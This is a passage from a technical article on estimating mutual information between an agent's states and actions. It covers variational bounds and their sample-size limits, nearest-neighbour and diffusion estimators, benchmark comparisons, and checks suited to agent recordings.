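An estimate of 6.9 bits from such a batch is therefore compatible with a true value of 10 bits or 1,000. Reaching 20 bits would take a batch of more than a million pairs, and the critic would have to score about a trillion combinations. Poole and colleagues also mix InfoNCE with NWJ, using a weight α that raises the ceiling to log₂(K/α). Lowering α brings back the wild fluctuations in NWJ's estimates when the true information is high.

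### Rare, enormous terms

If an agent's state determines which of 2²⁰ (about a million) equally likely actions it takes, the true mutual information between state and action is 20 bits, or 13.86 nats. A shuffled state-action pair matches with probability 1 in 2²⁰. The ideal ratio p(a|s)/p(a) is 2²⁰ for a matching pair and zero for any other. Its exact average over shuffled pairs is therefore 1, but the rare matches account for all of it.

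A sample of 1,000 shuffled pairs contains no match 99.9% of the time. The sample average is then 0 instead of 1, and NWJ with the ideal critic gives 14.86 nats, which is 1 nat too high. In about one run in a thousand, the sample contains a match, the average jumps to 1,049, and NWJ gives about −1,034 nats. The estimates are right on average, but no single run gives a useful one. With no match, MINE would have to take the logarithm of zero. With one match, it gives ln 1,000 nats, or about 10 bits, which is half the true value.

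In *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*, Song and Ermon (2019) proved that no choice of example avoids this. Let r be the ideal ratio. Its variance over the shuffled pairs is

E_shuffled[r²] − 1 = E_true[r] − 1 ≥ e^(E_true[ln r]) − 1 = e^I − 1

The first equality holds because a pair is r times as common among the true pairs as among the shuffled ones, so averaging r² over the shuffled pairs is the same as averaging r over the true ones. The inequality holds because the average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average. With n independent shuffled pairs, the variance of the sample average of r is therefore at least (e^I − 1)/n.

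This variance carries over directly to the NWJ estimate. Keeping the standard error at 0.1 nats takes at least 1,500 shuffled pairs for 4 bits of true information, 102,300 for 10 bits and 105 million for 20 bits. The same relationship holds for MINE when n is large. Training the critic further cannot help, because the proof already assumes a perfect critic.

An imperfect critic can have lower variance, but only by capturing less of the information. *A Reverse Jensen Inequality Result with Application to Mutual Information Estimation* (Wunder, Groß and colleagues, 2021) gives a similar bound for any critic, in which the variance grows exponentially with the amount of dependence that the critic's own scores imply.

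### Clipping the scores

Song and Ermon's own remedy, SMILE, limits how much any shuffled pair can contribute:

SMILE = E_true[T] − ln E_shuffled[ e^T, clipped to between e^(−τ) and e^τ ]

With τ = 5, each shuffled pair has a weight between 0.0067 and 148, while the true pairs keep their full scores. A smaller τ reduces the estimate's variance but can increase its bias.

For the obstacle agent, the ideal ratios of 1.8 and 0.2 lie well within the limits, so clipping changes nothing. For the agent with a million actions, clipping makes nearly every shuffled pair count as 0.0067 instead of 0, and the rare matches count as 148 instead of 2²⁰. The average falls from 1 to 0.0069, and SMILE gives 27 bits (18.8 nats) instead of 20 bits. The estimate barely varies from run to run, so the error is easy to miss. Clipping removes the guarantee of a lower bound, which is why Song and Ermon put "Lower-bound"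 in quotation marks in the method's full name.

### What no method can certify

InfoNCE has a ceiling, NWJ fluctuates and SMILE can overshoot. One might hope for a cleverer formula without these faults. McAllester and Stratos (2020), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, showed that there is a limit for every method that meets three conditions:

1. It receives N independent pairs and returns a number.
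2. It assumes nothing about the distribution that the pairs come from.
3. Whatever that distribution is, the number is a valid lower bound on the mutual information with a probability of at least 99%.

For any such method and any distribution, if N is at least 50, the number it reports is at most 2 ln N + 5 nats with at least 96% probability. The true information may be far larger, but the method can't certify that it is.

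The reason is related to the birthday problem. Suppose a researcher records 1,000 pairs of an image and a description, all different. The pairs might come from an unlimited supply, or from a fixed list of 68 million pairs that someone drew from that supply beforehand. A draw from the list has at most 26 bits of entropy, so the image and the description could share at most 26 bits. Yet 1,000 draws from the list contain a repeat less than 1% of the time, and without a repeat the data look exactly as they would if the supply were unlimited. A method that certified 50 bits from such data would therefore be wrong nearly every time the list was the real source. Doubling the sample lets the researcher rule out a list four times as long, which adds 2 bits to the amount a method can certify.

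McAllester and Stratos also prove a stricter limit of ln N. It applies to methods that would work for the KL divergence between any two distributions, such as MINE and NWJ, and it holds even if the method is given the exact distribution of true pairs and samples only the shuffled ones. Their proof mixes true pairs into the shuffled ones at a rate of one in N. This caps the divergence at ln N, because every true pair is at least 1/N as common in the mixture as in the true distribution. But a sample of N contains none of the added pairs at least a quarter of the time, so the method often cannot detect the change.

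| Information to certify, bits | Smallest N under the ln N limit | Smallest N under the 2 ln N + 5 limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | no more than 50 |
| 20 | 1.05 million | 84 |
| 50 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 2.8 million |

These sample sizes are minimums and may not be sufficient. The last column shows that the general theorem is less severe than people sometimes think, since it does not rule out certifying 50 bits from a few million samples. The sample sizes in the middle column apply to the estimators that researchers actually use, and InfoNCE needs a batch at least that large.

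The original MINE paper included a theorem stating that accurate estimates need far fewer samples. McAllester and Stratos found that the proof applied a standard inequality to the wrong quantity, and that the corrected sample requirement is exponential.

The ln N limit also depends on the 99% confidence level in its conditions. The proof allows a method that is right with probability 1 − δ to exceed the limit on up to a fraction 4δ of data sets. This fraction is 4% at 99% confidence and reaches 100% at 75% confidence, where the limit no longer applies.

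The independence condition is hard to meet with data from agents. An hour of driving recorded at 30 frames per second has 108,000 frames, for which ln N is 16.7 bits. If the scene changes only every ten seconds or so, the recording has closer to 360 independent samples, and ln N falls to 8.5 bits.

### Knowing more than the pairs

The lower-bound estimate from K states cannot exceed log K, and knowing the agent's action probabilities does not by itself remove this limit. Knowing them does provide an upper bound, to which the theorem does not apply.

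Knowing where the states come from helps more, because it can replace the missing assumption with a fact. Poole and colleagues describe a lower bound by David Barber and Felix Agakov that applies when the entropy of one variable is known:

I(S;A) ≥ H(S) + E[log₂ q(s|a)]

The decoder q is a network trained to reconstruct the state from the action, and the second term is the negative of its average loss. In a simulator, the experimenter chooses the state distribution and so knows H(S).

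Suppose a simulator sets 50 yes-or-no features of a scene by independent coin tosses, so H(S) is 50 bits. An agent writes a description of the scene, and a decoder reconstructs the features from the text with an average loss of 8 bits. Apart from sampling error, the text carries at least 42 bits about the scene. McAllester and Stratos give a confidence interval for an average loss that has a known maximum. If the decoder gives half its probability to a uniform guess, its loss cannot exceed 51 bits. With 10,000 new scenes, the margin at 99% confidence is 0.8 bits, so the experimenter can certify 41 bits. If H(S) were unknown, the theorem would limit the experimenter to certifying at most 34 bits from 10,000 samples.

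A human driver's surroundings have no known entropy, so this approach doesn't work for the driving recording.

### Assuming a simple structure

Many images have thousands of pixels but vary in only a few ways that matter. In *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025) argue that the number of samples needed grows with the number of these hidden dimensions, not the number of pixels. They derive that d hidden dimensions sharing information I require roughly d²/I samples. Going from 10 hidden dimensions to 100 with the same total information requires about a hundred times as many samples, because each dimension contributes a weaker signal.

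With 10 hidden dimensions inside 500 visible ones, 256 samples were enough to recover 4 bits. This is encouraging for high-dimensional data and consistent with the theorem, since 4 bits is below ln 256, which is 8 bits. But the result depends on the hidden structure being simple. With 100 hidden dimensions, 100,000 samples were not enough to recover the 4 bits.

The stronger assumption that all the variables are normally distributed can remove the ceiling, because their correlations then determine the mutual information I, and correlations are easy to estimate. But a single pair of variables still cannot yield many bits in practice. *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese et al., 2026) shows that an error in the correlation grows by a factor of e^(2I) in the estimate. A correlation of 0.999999 corresponds to 9.5 bits, and single-precision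 arithmetic can hardly distinguish it from 1. Fifty pairs with a correlation of 0.87 carry 50 bits in total and avoid this problem.

### Giving up the guarantee

McAllester and Stratos propose an estimator that has no guarantees but can give large values. It uses the identity I(S;A) = H(A) − H(A|S). One network learns to predict the action without the state as input, and another learns to predict it from the state. The estimate is the first network's average loss minus the second's.

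Each loss is an upper bound on the corresponding entropy, but the difference between the two losses can be higher or lower than the true information. Suppose the true entropies are 60 and 20 bits, so the information is 40 bits. Losses of 68 and 23 bits would give an estimate of 45 bits, and losses of 62 and 30 would give 32. If the agent's action probabilities are available, they can replace the second network, which makes the estimate an upper bound again.

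The method gave about 55 bits for English sentences and their German translations and 120 bits for pairs of related news articles. Shuffled pairs, for which the true value is zero, gave about −2.5 bits in both cases. The large values are plausible, but a better language model could change them. McAllester and Stratos observe that a large certified lower bound on entropy would prove that no future model could predict the data much better, so it's not surprising that such a bound can't be obtained.

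A classifier can also reduce the amount of information a critic has to estimate. In *On the Effectiveness of Hybrid Mutual Information Estimation*, Federici, Ruhe and Forré (2023) sort the states into groups and use a classifier to estimate how much the actions reveal about the group. They then shuffle actions only among states in the same group, and a critic estimates the remaining information. The variance grows exponentially only with this remainder. If the actions carry 15 bits about the states and the groups account for 9 of them, the critic has 6 left to estimate, and the factor in Song and Ermon's bound falls from 32,767 to 63.

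### Diffusion estimators

Diffusion models learn to remove noise, and many image generators work this way. Franzese, Bounoua and Michiardi (2023), in *MINDE*, use them to measure information. One version of the method works as follows for a continuous action, such as a joint angle:

1. The program adds random noise to recorded actions at many levels, from almost none to so much that nothing of the action is left.
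2. At each level, a network learns the direction in which a noisy action becomes more probable. It learns this both with and without access to the state.
3. The program measures the squared distance between the two directions and adds the results up over all noise levels.

If the state is irrelevant to the action, the two directions are the same and the total is zero. If the state shows that the arm must reach to the left, the network that has access to it will pull a noisy angle to the left, while the other can only pull it towards the average. When the variance t of the noise serves as the noise level, the formula is

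I(S;A) = ½ ∫ E‖direction with state − direction without state‖² dt

We can check it on the earlier arm joint, whose average position varied by 10° from state to state and whose motor noise was 1°. At noise level t, the average squared distance is 1/(1 + t) − 1/(101 + t). Half the area under this curve is ½ ln 101 = 2.31 nats, or 3.33 bits, as before.

Neither the number of samples nor the batch size puts a fixed ceiling on this estimate. The method instead assumes smoothness, meaning that the directions change gradually as the action changes. According to Foresti and colleagues, for a fixed degree of smoothness, the required number of samples grows in proportion to the number of action variables and more slowly than the information. But they warn that this assumption hides part of the difficulty. For two correlated normal variables, each additional bit makes the directions about four times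 as steep. The method therefore works much better with 23 bits spread over seven joints than with 23 bits in one.

Steepness also prevents the calculation from starting at zero noise, so the estimate misses the information that the smallest amount of noise destroys. With a motor noise of 0.1°, the joint carries 6.64 bits, but an integral that starts at t = 0.01 gives only 6.14. However, Foresti and colleagues found that the method tended to overestimate when data were scarce. If the network learns the two directions imperfectly, any false disagreement between them counts as information.

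A related method, *FMMI* (Butakov, Semenenko and colleagues, 2025), uses no noise. It trains a network to give every point a velocity, so that the resulting flow carries shuffled pairs to where the true pairs are. True pairs fill less space because the action depends on the state, so the flow has to contract, and the average logarithm of the contraction factor is the mutual information. If the volume shrinks to a quarter everywhere, for example, the information is 2 bits.

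The method needs continuous variables and smooth distributions. Butakov and colleagues prove an error bound that falls as N^(−1/(d+5)), where N is the number of samples and d is the number of dimensions. In ten dimensions, halving this bound takes about 33,000 (2¹⁵) times as many samples. Real errors may fall much faster, for reasons the proof doesn't cover.

### Which agents stay below the ceiling

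The limits are not a serious obstacle for an agent with few actions, however detailed its images. An Atari player with 18 actions uses at most 4.17 bits per decision, which is below the 7-bit ceiling on estimates from a batch of 128.

Estimating the information for such an agent does not require a critic. A classifier can be trained to predict the action from the image, and the decoder's bound then applies with the roles exchanged, because H(A) can be estimated well from a few action frequencies. Suppose four moves are equally common, so that H(A) is 2 bits, and the classifier's average loss is 0.7 bits on 10,000 new, independent decisions. The moves then carry at least 2 − 0.7 = 1.3 bits about the image, up to sampling error. If the classifier never gives any move a probability below 1%, the margin for that error is about 0.1 bits at 99% confidence.

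A low estimate is much weaker evidence, because the network may have failed to detect a dependence. For example, a robot that picks one of four moves based on a single flickering pixel uses 2 bits of information, but a classifier that does not detect the pixel gives an estimate of zero.

The information available to an agent, I(S;O), can easily exceed the ceiling. An image that clearly shows 30 independent yes-or-no features carries 30 bits, for which InfoNCE would need a batch of about a billion. A 300-token answer also carries 30 bits about its prompt if each token contributes a tenth of a bit. The same ceiling causes the 3-bit limit on estimates from batches of eight prompts, mentioned earlier for language models trained on puzzles. It is one reason *MaxIM* (Jeong, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2026) uses a bound based on prediction instead of InfoNCE for a language agent's memory.

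Long sequences of simple actions are the hardest case. Sixty decisions by the Atari player can carry up to 250 bits in total, and certifying that many bits without assumptions would take more than 10³⁶ episodes. Directed information divides the total into sixty terms of at most 4.17 bits each. But estimating each term requires comparing actions that followed the same earlier moves, and after ten decisions there are 3.6 trillion possible sequences of moves, few of which will ever repeat. A network that predicts the next move from the earlier ones can make up for the lack of repeats. If a second network also has to estimate the agent's action probabilities, however, the errors can again make the estimate too high or too low, and they can add up over sixty steps.

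## How estimators perform in tests, and how to check an estimate

Researchers measure how far off an estimator usually is by running it on data whose mutual information they already know. These tests are needed because the theorems limit what can be guaranteed about an estimate but don't give its typical error.

### Building a test with a known answer

The simplest tests use two normally distributed variables with correlation ρ, for which

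I(X;Y) = −½ log₂ (1 − ρ²)

An estimator can do well on such data just by measuring correlations, so test designers transform the variables in reversible ways. This doesn't change the mutual information, because the original variables can still be recovered.

In *Discrete Bridges for Mutual Information Estimation*, Zabarianska, Kholkin and colleagues (2026) send four coordinates through noisy channels and draw them as rectangles in black-and-white 32 × 32-pixel images. Because the coordinates can be read off the images, two images share exactly as many bits as the two sets of coordinates, even though each image has 1,024 pixels.

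Pairs of real images can also share a known number of bits. A tester picks one of the ten digits at random and takes two different handwritten examples of it. If every image clearly shows its digit, the two images share log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits. Foresti and colleagues extend this idea to continuous variables by using two correlated numbers to set the brightness of two images. They also train neural networks to bend a cloud of points reversibly into circles, crescents or an S-shaped sheet.

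### The KSG estimator

Many tests include an older method that needs no neural network. KSG takes its name from Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger, who introduced it in *Estimating Mutual Information* (2004). For N recorded pairs of a state and an action, it works as follows:

1. The distance between two pairs is the difference between their states or the difference between their actions, whichever is larger.
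2. For each pair, the program finds the distance to the k-th nearest other pair.
3. It counts how many states lie closer than this distance, ignoring the actions (n_s), and how many actions do, ignoring the states (n_a).
4. It averages over all pairs to get the estimate in nats:

I = ψ(k) + ψ(N) − average of [ψ(n_s + 1) + ψ(n_a + 1)]

Suppose there are 1,000 pairs, k is 5, and a typical pair has 25 states and 25 actions within the distance. If states and actions were unrelated, about 25 × 25 ÷ 1,000 = 0.625 pairs would be close in both. There are 5, which is eight times as many and suggests log₂ 8 = 3 bits. The exact formula uses the digamma function, ψ, which is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers. It corrects for small counts and gives 2.8 bits.

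In Kraskov and colleagues' simulations, the average estimate for independent variables was zero at every sample size they tried, though they could not prove that this always holds. Gao, Oh and Viswanath proved in *Demystifying Fixed k-Nearest Neighbor Information Estimators* (2016) that the estimate approaches the true value as the sample grows, but it can do so very slowly. According to *Conditional Mutual Information Estimation for Mixed Discrete and Continuous Variables* (2019), the bound on the bias shrinks roughly as N^(−1/d), where N is the number of samples and d is the two variables' combined number of dimensions. Halving this bound takes 4 times as many samples in 2 dimensions and about a million times as many in 20.

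KSG also assumes that no two values are identical. *Quantifying the informativity of emission lines to infer physical conditions* (2024) warns that duplicates can bias the estimate unless one adds a little noise or transforms the data. A robot with four possible moves constantly produces duplicates, as does a camera facing an unchanging scene.

### Seven estimators compared

Foresti and colleagues compared KSG and a related nearest-neighbour method, WKL, with three variational estimators (MINE, NWJ and InfoNCE) and two versions of the diffusion method MINDE. Their main tests used 10,000 pairs with one to three dimensions per variable and between 0 and 14.4 bits of information. In a separate test with 100,000 pairs, they raised the number of dimensions to 64 and let the information grow with it. The average estimates for correlated normal variables, converted from nats, were:

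| Dimensions per variable | True bits | KSG | InfoNCE | MINE | MINDE (conditional) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.6 | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 11.5 | 10.6 | 8.6 | 9.6 | 11.3 |
| 8 | 23.1 | 12.9 | 9.0 | 14.1 | 22.6 |
| 64 | 184.7 | 7.1 | 9.0 | 13.7 | 143.7 |

KSG was more accurate than the variational methods up to four dimensions. Between 8 and 64 dimensions, its estimate fell by almost half, although the true value rose eightfold. InfoNCE levelled off at 9 bits, its maximum for a batch of 512. Only the diffusion method was consistently near the true value. WKL averaged 88 bits in 64 dimensions, but its runs had a standard deviation of 35 bits.

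KSG's advantage in low dimensions depends on the data. On 10,000 pairs from a heavy-tailed distribution with 14.4 bits of mutual information, KSG was off by 2.6 bits on average and the best variational method by 5.7. But on normal variables with 7.2 bits of mutual information, KSG was off by 1.2 bits, and MINE and InfoNCE by 0.4.

The diffusion method needs much more data than the variational methods. For four-dimensional normal variables that share 11.5 bits of information, the conditional version of MINDE gave 520 bits from 100 pairs, 42 from 1,000 and 11.7 from 10,000. MINE's estimates were steady but too low, at 9.0 bits from 100 pairs and 9.6 from 100,000. Foresti and colleagues found that variational estimators stay accurate with as few as 500 samples when the variables share little information. Averaged over all the distributions they tested, MINE's error was about 2.2 bits with both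 500 and 10,000 samples, so a shortage of data was not the main cause of its error.

Transforming the variables made every method less accurate. InfoNCE was off by 0.04 bits for normally distributed variables with 2.9 bits of information, but by 1.6 bits after a network had bent similar variables into an S-shaped sheet. KSG's error rose from 0.07 bits to 1.0. A much milder change also made MINDE less accurate. When Foresti and colleagues rescaled each of the 64 normally distributed variables to spread its values evenly between 0 and 1, MINDE's estimate fell from 144 bits to 72, although the true value was still 185.

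In one test, the "rare event channel", both variables often take one fixed value that carries little information, and the remaining pairs carry a lot. An agent that usually does the same thing would produce similar data, such as a car that mostly drives straight ahead but sometimes makes one of many precise manoeuvres. When the true value was 4.3 bits, MINE was off by 1.4 bits on this channel and by 0.07 bits on normal variables.

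### Results on images

Foresti and colleagues built 50,000 pairs of images from the MNIST handwritten digits. KSG, WKL and InfoNCE did not finish within the time limit. When the paired images shared the same digit, which amounts to 3.3 bits of information, MINE was off by 0.6 bits, conditional MINDE by 0.7 and NWJ by 2.0. When they shared 7.2 bits through their brightness, MINE was off by 3.3 bits, conditional MINDE by 1.3 and NWJ by 5.0.

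The variational estimators failed completely on the pixels of CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs of ten kinds of object. Foresti and colleagues then used an image-recognition network to reduce each photograph to 16 numbers. With these numbers as input, KSG was accurate to within 0.02 bits and the variational estimators to within 0.05 bits.

Compressing the images first is therefore a good idea, but it is harder when studying an agent than it was in this test. The photographs in a pair shared only the kind of object they showed, which image-recognition networks are good at extracting. An agent's actions may depend on a detail that the network discards, and the estimate would then be too low.

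### Repeating the estimate with less data

Outside such tests the true value is unknown, so one needs signs that an estimate has gone wrong. Abdelaleem and colleagues propose a protocol that repeats the estimate on smaller and smaller parts of the data:

1. Start with InfoNCE. If the estimate comes close to the ceiling for the batch size, use a larger batch or switch to a version of SMILE that adds noise to the critic's internal description of each variable.
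2. While the critic trains, track the estimate on held-out pairs. Stop where this value peaks and report the estimate on the training pairs at that moment.
3. Split the data into two equal parts, then three, and so on up to ten. Estimate the information separately in each part and average the results for each number of parts.
4. Increase the size of the critic's internal description until the estimates stop rising.
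5. Plot the averages against the number of parts. If the points lie on a straight line, extend it to zero parts, which corresponds to unlimited data. The scatter around the line gives an interval for the result.
6. If the points curve, leave out the smallest parts and try again. If only five or fewer divisions remain, report that the estimate is unreliable.

Suppose the full data set gives 3.6 bits, halves give 3.2 on average and quarters give 2.4. Each additional part lowers the estimate by 0.4 bits, so the line reaches 4.0 bits at zero parts. We expect a straight line if the error is proportional to 1/N, because splitting the data into γ parts multiplies such an error by γ.

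The second step departs from the usual advice to evaluate a critic only on new pairs. Abdelaleem and colleagues argue that the held-out value is too low on average when the critic is close to ideal. The protocol never significantly overestimated the information in their experiments, but the number it reports is no longer a lower bound, even in expectation.

In the earlier test, which hid 4 bits in 500-dimensional data, the protocol gave 4.1 ± 0.2 bits from 256 samples. From 16,384 samples it gave 3.7 ± 0.1, an interval that excludes the true value. The interval accounts for the scatter of the estimates around the line, but not for an error that affects all of them equally. Other methods did much worse on the larger sample. KSG gave between 1 and 2.8 bits and did not stabilize as the sample grew, and the two versions of MINDE gave 131 and 412 bits.

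On pairs of distorted and noisy MNIST digits that shared 3.32 bits, the protocol gave an estimate of 3.13 ± 0.12 bits from 16,384 samples. With fewer than about 4,000 samples, the estimates dropped below the line. On CIFAR-100 photographs, the estimate levelled off at about 4 bits when the critic used features from a pretrained network. The maximum would be 6.6 bits if all 100 kinds of object were easy to tell apart. Abdelaleem and colleagues attribute the gap to similar-looking classes, though the features may also have lost some information. A network trained from scratch was still improving at 100,000 samples.

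The protocol's warnings are less dependable than its estimates. In a standard collection of 40 smaller tests, it flagged six results as unreliable, but all six were within 0.06 bits of the true value. In two other tests from the collection, on normal variables twisted into spirals, it accepted estimates of 1.00 ± 0.06 and 0.92 ± 0.06 bits when the true value was 1.47 bits. A critic with 256 units per layer instead of 16 gave 1.43 and 1.50 bits, but the protocol flagged the second result as unreliable.

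A straight line therefore indicates that the estimate has enough data for its critic. It doesn't show that the critic is good enough, so one also has to try a larger critic. When Abdelaleem and colleagues applied the procedure to another estimator, GAN-DIME, the procedure accepted an estimate of 1.14 ± 0.15 bits from 256 samples in the 4-bit test. They then added a check for whether the points from the smallest parts all lie on the same side of the line.

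### Self-consistency tests

Song and Ermon check estimators on real images without knowing the true value, by using rules that mutual information always obeys. They estimate how much an image shares with a copy of it that shows only the top few rows, and then test three things:

- **Independence:** if the copy shows no rows at all, the estimate should be zero.
- **Data processing:** adding a second copy that shows even fewer rows should not change the estimate, because it contains nothing new.
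- **Additivity:** two unrelated images, each with its own partial copy, should give twice the estimate for one.

None of the four methods they tried on MNIST and CIFAR-10 passed all three tests:

| Method | Independence | Data processing | Additivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| InfoNCE | passed | passed | failed |
| SMILE | passed | passed | failed |
| MINE | passed | failed on MNIST | failed |
| Separate models of each distribution | failed | failed on CIFAR-10 | passed |

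The estimates from the first three methods came close to doubling only when the copies showed very few rows. With more rows, the second image added almost nothing. A ceiling on the estimates would have this effect, since an estimator that has reached its limit on one image cannot double its estimate for two.

Passing the tests does not make an estimate accurate. An estimator that always gave exactly half the true value would pass all three.

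### Checking an estimate for an agent

None of these studies tested estimators on an agent's trajectories, in which each step resembles the one before. Kraskov and colleagues assume that samples are independent, and the other methods also rely on having many independent samples.

Suppose a robot completes ten episodes of 1,000 steps each. Each episode has its own wallpaper, and at the start of each one the robot tosses a coin to decide whether to go left or right throughout. The wallpaper has no influence on the robot. But a critic can learn which wallpaper went with which direction, and if the coin came up heads five times, the estimate will be a full bit of information. Holding out whole episodes exposes this error, but holding out a random tenth of the frames does not, because those frames show the same ten wallpapers as the training frames.

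This procedure adapts the published methods to a recording of camera images and moves. The steps marked "untested" are suggestions that none of these studies has tried.

1. **Split by episode (untested).** Keep all the steps of an episode together when dividing the data for training, for holding out or for the smaller parts in Abdelaleem and colleagues' protocol. With KSG, look for neighbours only in other episodes.

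2. **Plant a known number of bits (untested on agents).** Draw a small square in one of the four corners of each image, chosen at random, and replace the recorded move with an artificial one. With probability 0.8 the artificial move is the one assigned to that corner, and otherwise it is a random choice among all four. It then matches the corner 85% of the time, and each of the other moves occurs 5% of the time, so the images and moves share

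   2 + 0.85 log₂ 0.85 + 0.15 log₂ 0.05 = 1.15 bits.

The noise comes from one of Foresti and colleagues' test channels, and Zabarianska and colleagues' rectangles are a precedent for drawing the squares. The squares can be added to existing images, so this step also works for a recording of a human driver.

3. **Make the planted signal as persistent as the real one (untested).** If the scene typically changes every ten steps, keep the square and the artificial move the same for ten steps as well. Each step still carries 1.15 bits, but 10,000 steps now contain only 1,000 independent examples. A square that changed at every step would make the test too easy.

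4. **Vary the amount and the visibility.** Making the artificial move random in all, half or none of the cases plants 0, 0.45 or 2 bits. Smaller squares show how faint a cue the estimator can still find. For an agent with richer actions, one can plant several squares, each with its own artificial action. Six of them carry 6.9 bits, and adding more shows where the estimates level off.

5. **Test additivity (untested on agents).** Combine each step with one from an unrelated episode, so that the state is a pair of images and the action a pair of moves. The estimate should double.

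6. **Compare with the agent's own probabilities where possible (untested).** For a network with a few actions, these give the used information almost exactly. Running the estimator on the recorded moves alone shows how much it misses when the dependence is real rather than planted.

A recording whose steps are correlated can contain much less data than its length suggests. If a quantity's correlation between successive steps is r, and the correlation fades geometrically as steps get further apart, then n steps determine its average about as well as n(1 − r)/(1 + r) independent ones. With r = 0.9, 10,000 steps are equivalent to about 526 independent ones. Mutual information isn't a simple average, so the formula is only a rough guide to how many episodes to record.

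If the estimator recovers only 0.6 of the 1.15 planted bits, a low estimate for the real agent is weak evidence that the true value is low. One can't correct the estimate by doubling it, because the agent may respond to cues that are easier or harder to find than a square in a corner. An estimator that finds bits when none were planted is a more serious problem, because its positive results for the agent could also be false.

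## Choosing a description of the state

A planted signal tests how well an estimator works on a given description of the state, but not whether the description is suitable. The number of bits of goal-relevant information depends on which variables describe the state and how much weight each state gets. Both choices affect the result even in a world small enough for exact calculation.

### One robot, five descriptions

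The wallpaper robot always makes a good move on the nine squares, and when up and right are equally good, it chooses between them by the colour of the wallpaper. Suppose a noise-free camera records the scene, someone writes a caption that mentions only the robot's row, and a small network compresses each picture to a single number. If the network is trained to rebuild the picture from that number, it may keep the wallpaper's colour and discard the robot's position, because the wallpaper covers most of the picture.

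| Description of the state | Bits used |
|---|---|
| Simulator variables: square and wallpaper | 1 |
| Simulator variables: square only | 0.5 |
| Camera image | 1 |
| Caption that names the row | 0.311 |
| Learned feature: wallpaper colour | 0.189 |

The robot always goes right in the top row. In the other two rows, which make up three quarters of the cases, it goes up two thirds of the time. The caption therefore carries 1 − ¾ × H(⅓) = 0.311 bits of information about the move.

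The data processing inequality explains the order. A description computed from another without access to the action cannot carry more bits about the action than the original. Cropping an image, shrinking it, captioning it or passing it through a network can lower the true value but not raise it. A reversible change, such as converting positions from centimetres to inches, leaves it the same.

For an agent without memory, the complete observation gives the highest value, unless the description includes the agent's own random seed. Simulator variables can give less. For example, if the robot ignores the wallpaper and, on the free squares, chooses its move by whether one noisy pixel is bright, the image carries 1 bit about the move. The square and the wallpaper together carry only 0.5 bits, because they don't determine the noise.

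The condition about access to the action is easy to violate. A person who captions a video after watching the robot move might write "the robot heads for the right-hand wall". This caption can carry the full bit even if nothing visible before the move determined the robot's direction.

The inequality applies only to true values. An estimate from compressed images can be higher than one from raw pixels because the estimator works better on a few numbers, as happened with the colour photographs in Foresti and colleagues' tests. An estimate that is a valid lower bound for the compressed description is also a valid lower bound for the image.

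The number of bits a task requires is less sensitive to extra variables than the number a policy uses. The charger task requires 0.5 bits whether or not the description includes the wallpaper, because averaging a policy's action probabilities over both wallpaper colours gives a policy that earns the same reward and uses no more bits. Leaving out a variable that matters is worse, since a policy that depends only on the wallpaper's colour cannot reach the maximum reward.

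### How often each state counts

The bumper robot goes up until there is a wall above it and then goes right. Earlier calculations gave each of the eight squares equal weight, which made its used information 0.811 bits. But a robot that keeps moving until it reaches the charger does not visit all squares equally often. In one run from each of the eight squares, it makes 18 moves in total, 9 up and 9 right. The used information is again the entropy of the moves, which is now 1 bit.

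| States that count | Bits per step |
|---|---|
| Eight squares, equally | 0.811 |
| Squares visited from a random start | 1 |
| Squares visited from the bottom right corner | 0 |
| Random start, then waiting at the charger until step 100 | 0.18 |

The policy is the same in every row. From the bottom right corner, the robot only goes up, so its moves carry no information. In the last row, waiting counts as a third action, and the robot waits on almost 98% of the steps.

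*Reinforcement Learning with Simple Sequence Priors* (2023) uses the states the agent itself visits and counts action frequencies over 50 episodes of a deterministic policy. *Deep RL With Information Constrained Policies* (2020) defines the action marginal through the stationary distribution, which is how often the policy visits each state in the long run. This distribution suits tasks that never end, but in a task with a final goal it puts all its weight on the goal, and the bits per step fall to zero.

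Archer, Catenacci Volpi and colleagues (2021) avoid this in *A space of goals* by counting only the time before the agent arrives. Their "live" distribution, which corresponds to the second row of the table, gives the probability of finding the agent in each state at a random moment of an unfinished run. Like van Dijk and Polani, they reject equal weights for the states.

The weights also affect how many bits each move requires, because that number depends on how common the action is overall. In one of Archer and colleagues' examples, the goal lies towards the lower right of a 5 × 5 grid, so the agent mostly moves down and right. Stepping down onto the goal from the square above requires 1.35 bits, which corresponds to an action that makes up about 39% of all moves. Stepping up from the square below requires 3.22 bits, which corresponds to about 11%.

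Which weights to use depends on the purpose. Weighting states by the agent's own visits suits measuring how much information it processes in normal operation, including any reduction it achieves by avoiding states where decisions are hard. But important behaviour that occurs rarely can then add almost nothing to the measure. Suppose a robot stops whenever a person steps in front of it, which happens once in 1,000 steps, and otherwise drives on. Its actions carry 0.011 bits per step about whether a person is there. In a test where a person appears in half the steps, the same policy's actions carry 1 bit per step. A fixed set of test states is better for comparing how two policies respond to the same situations, although a network may act arbitrarily in states it never encountered in training.

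### Text with many wordings

Text adds a problem of its own, because many sentences can describe the same state. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, dealt with this while measuring how much language model agents influence their surroundings. Empowerment usually means the largest number of bits that an agent's actions could carry about what it will later observe. They measure "effective" empowerment, which uses the actions that the agent really takes:

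I(action; future state | current state)

This quantity is an average over the states the agent visits, with the future state picked a random number of steps ahead. Unlike goal-relevant information, it concerns what follows from an action instead of what the action depends on, and it does not refer to a goal.

*Empowerment* (2013) explains that empowerment also depends on the description of the state. Suppose the left button opens the door in one room and the right button opens the door in another. An agent that knows which room it is in can control the door, which gives it 1 bit of empowerment. If the description does not distinguish the rooms, each button opens the door half the time, and the calculated empowerment is zero.

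Estimates based on counting fail when the same state is described in different words. If an agent chooses equally among four moves and each leads to a different square, its actions carry 2 bits about the next square. But if every description of the current position has its own wording, each wording occurs with only one action and one outcome, so the counts show no dependence between action and outcome given that wording, and the estimate is zero. For I(S;A), the estimate is too high instead, because when states never repeat it equals the full entropy of the actions.

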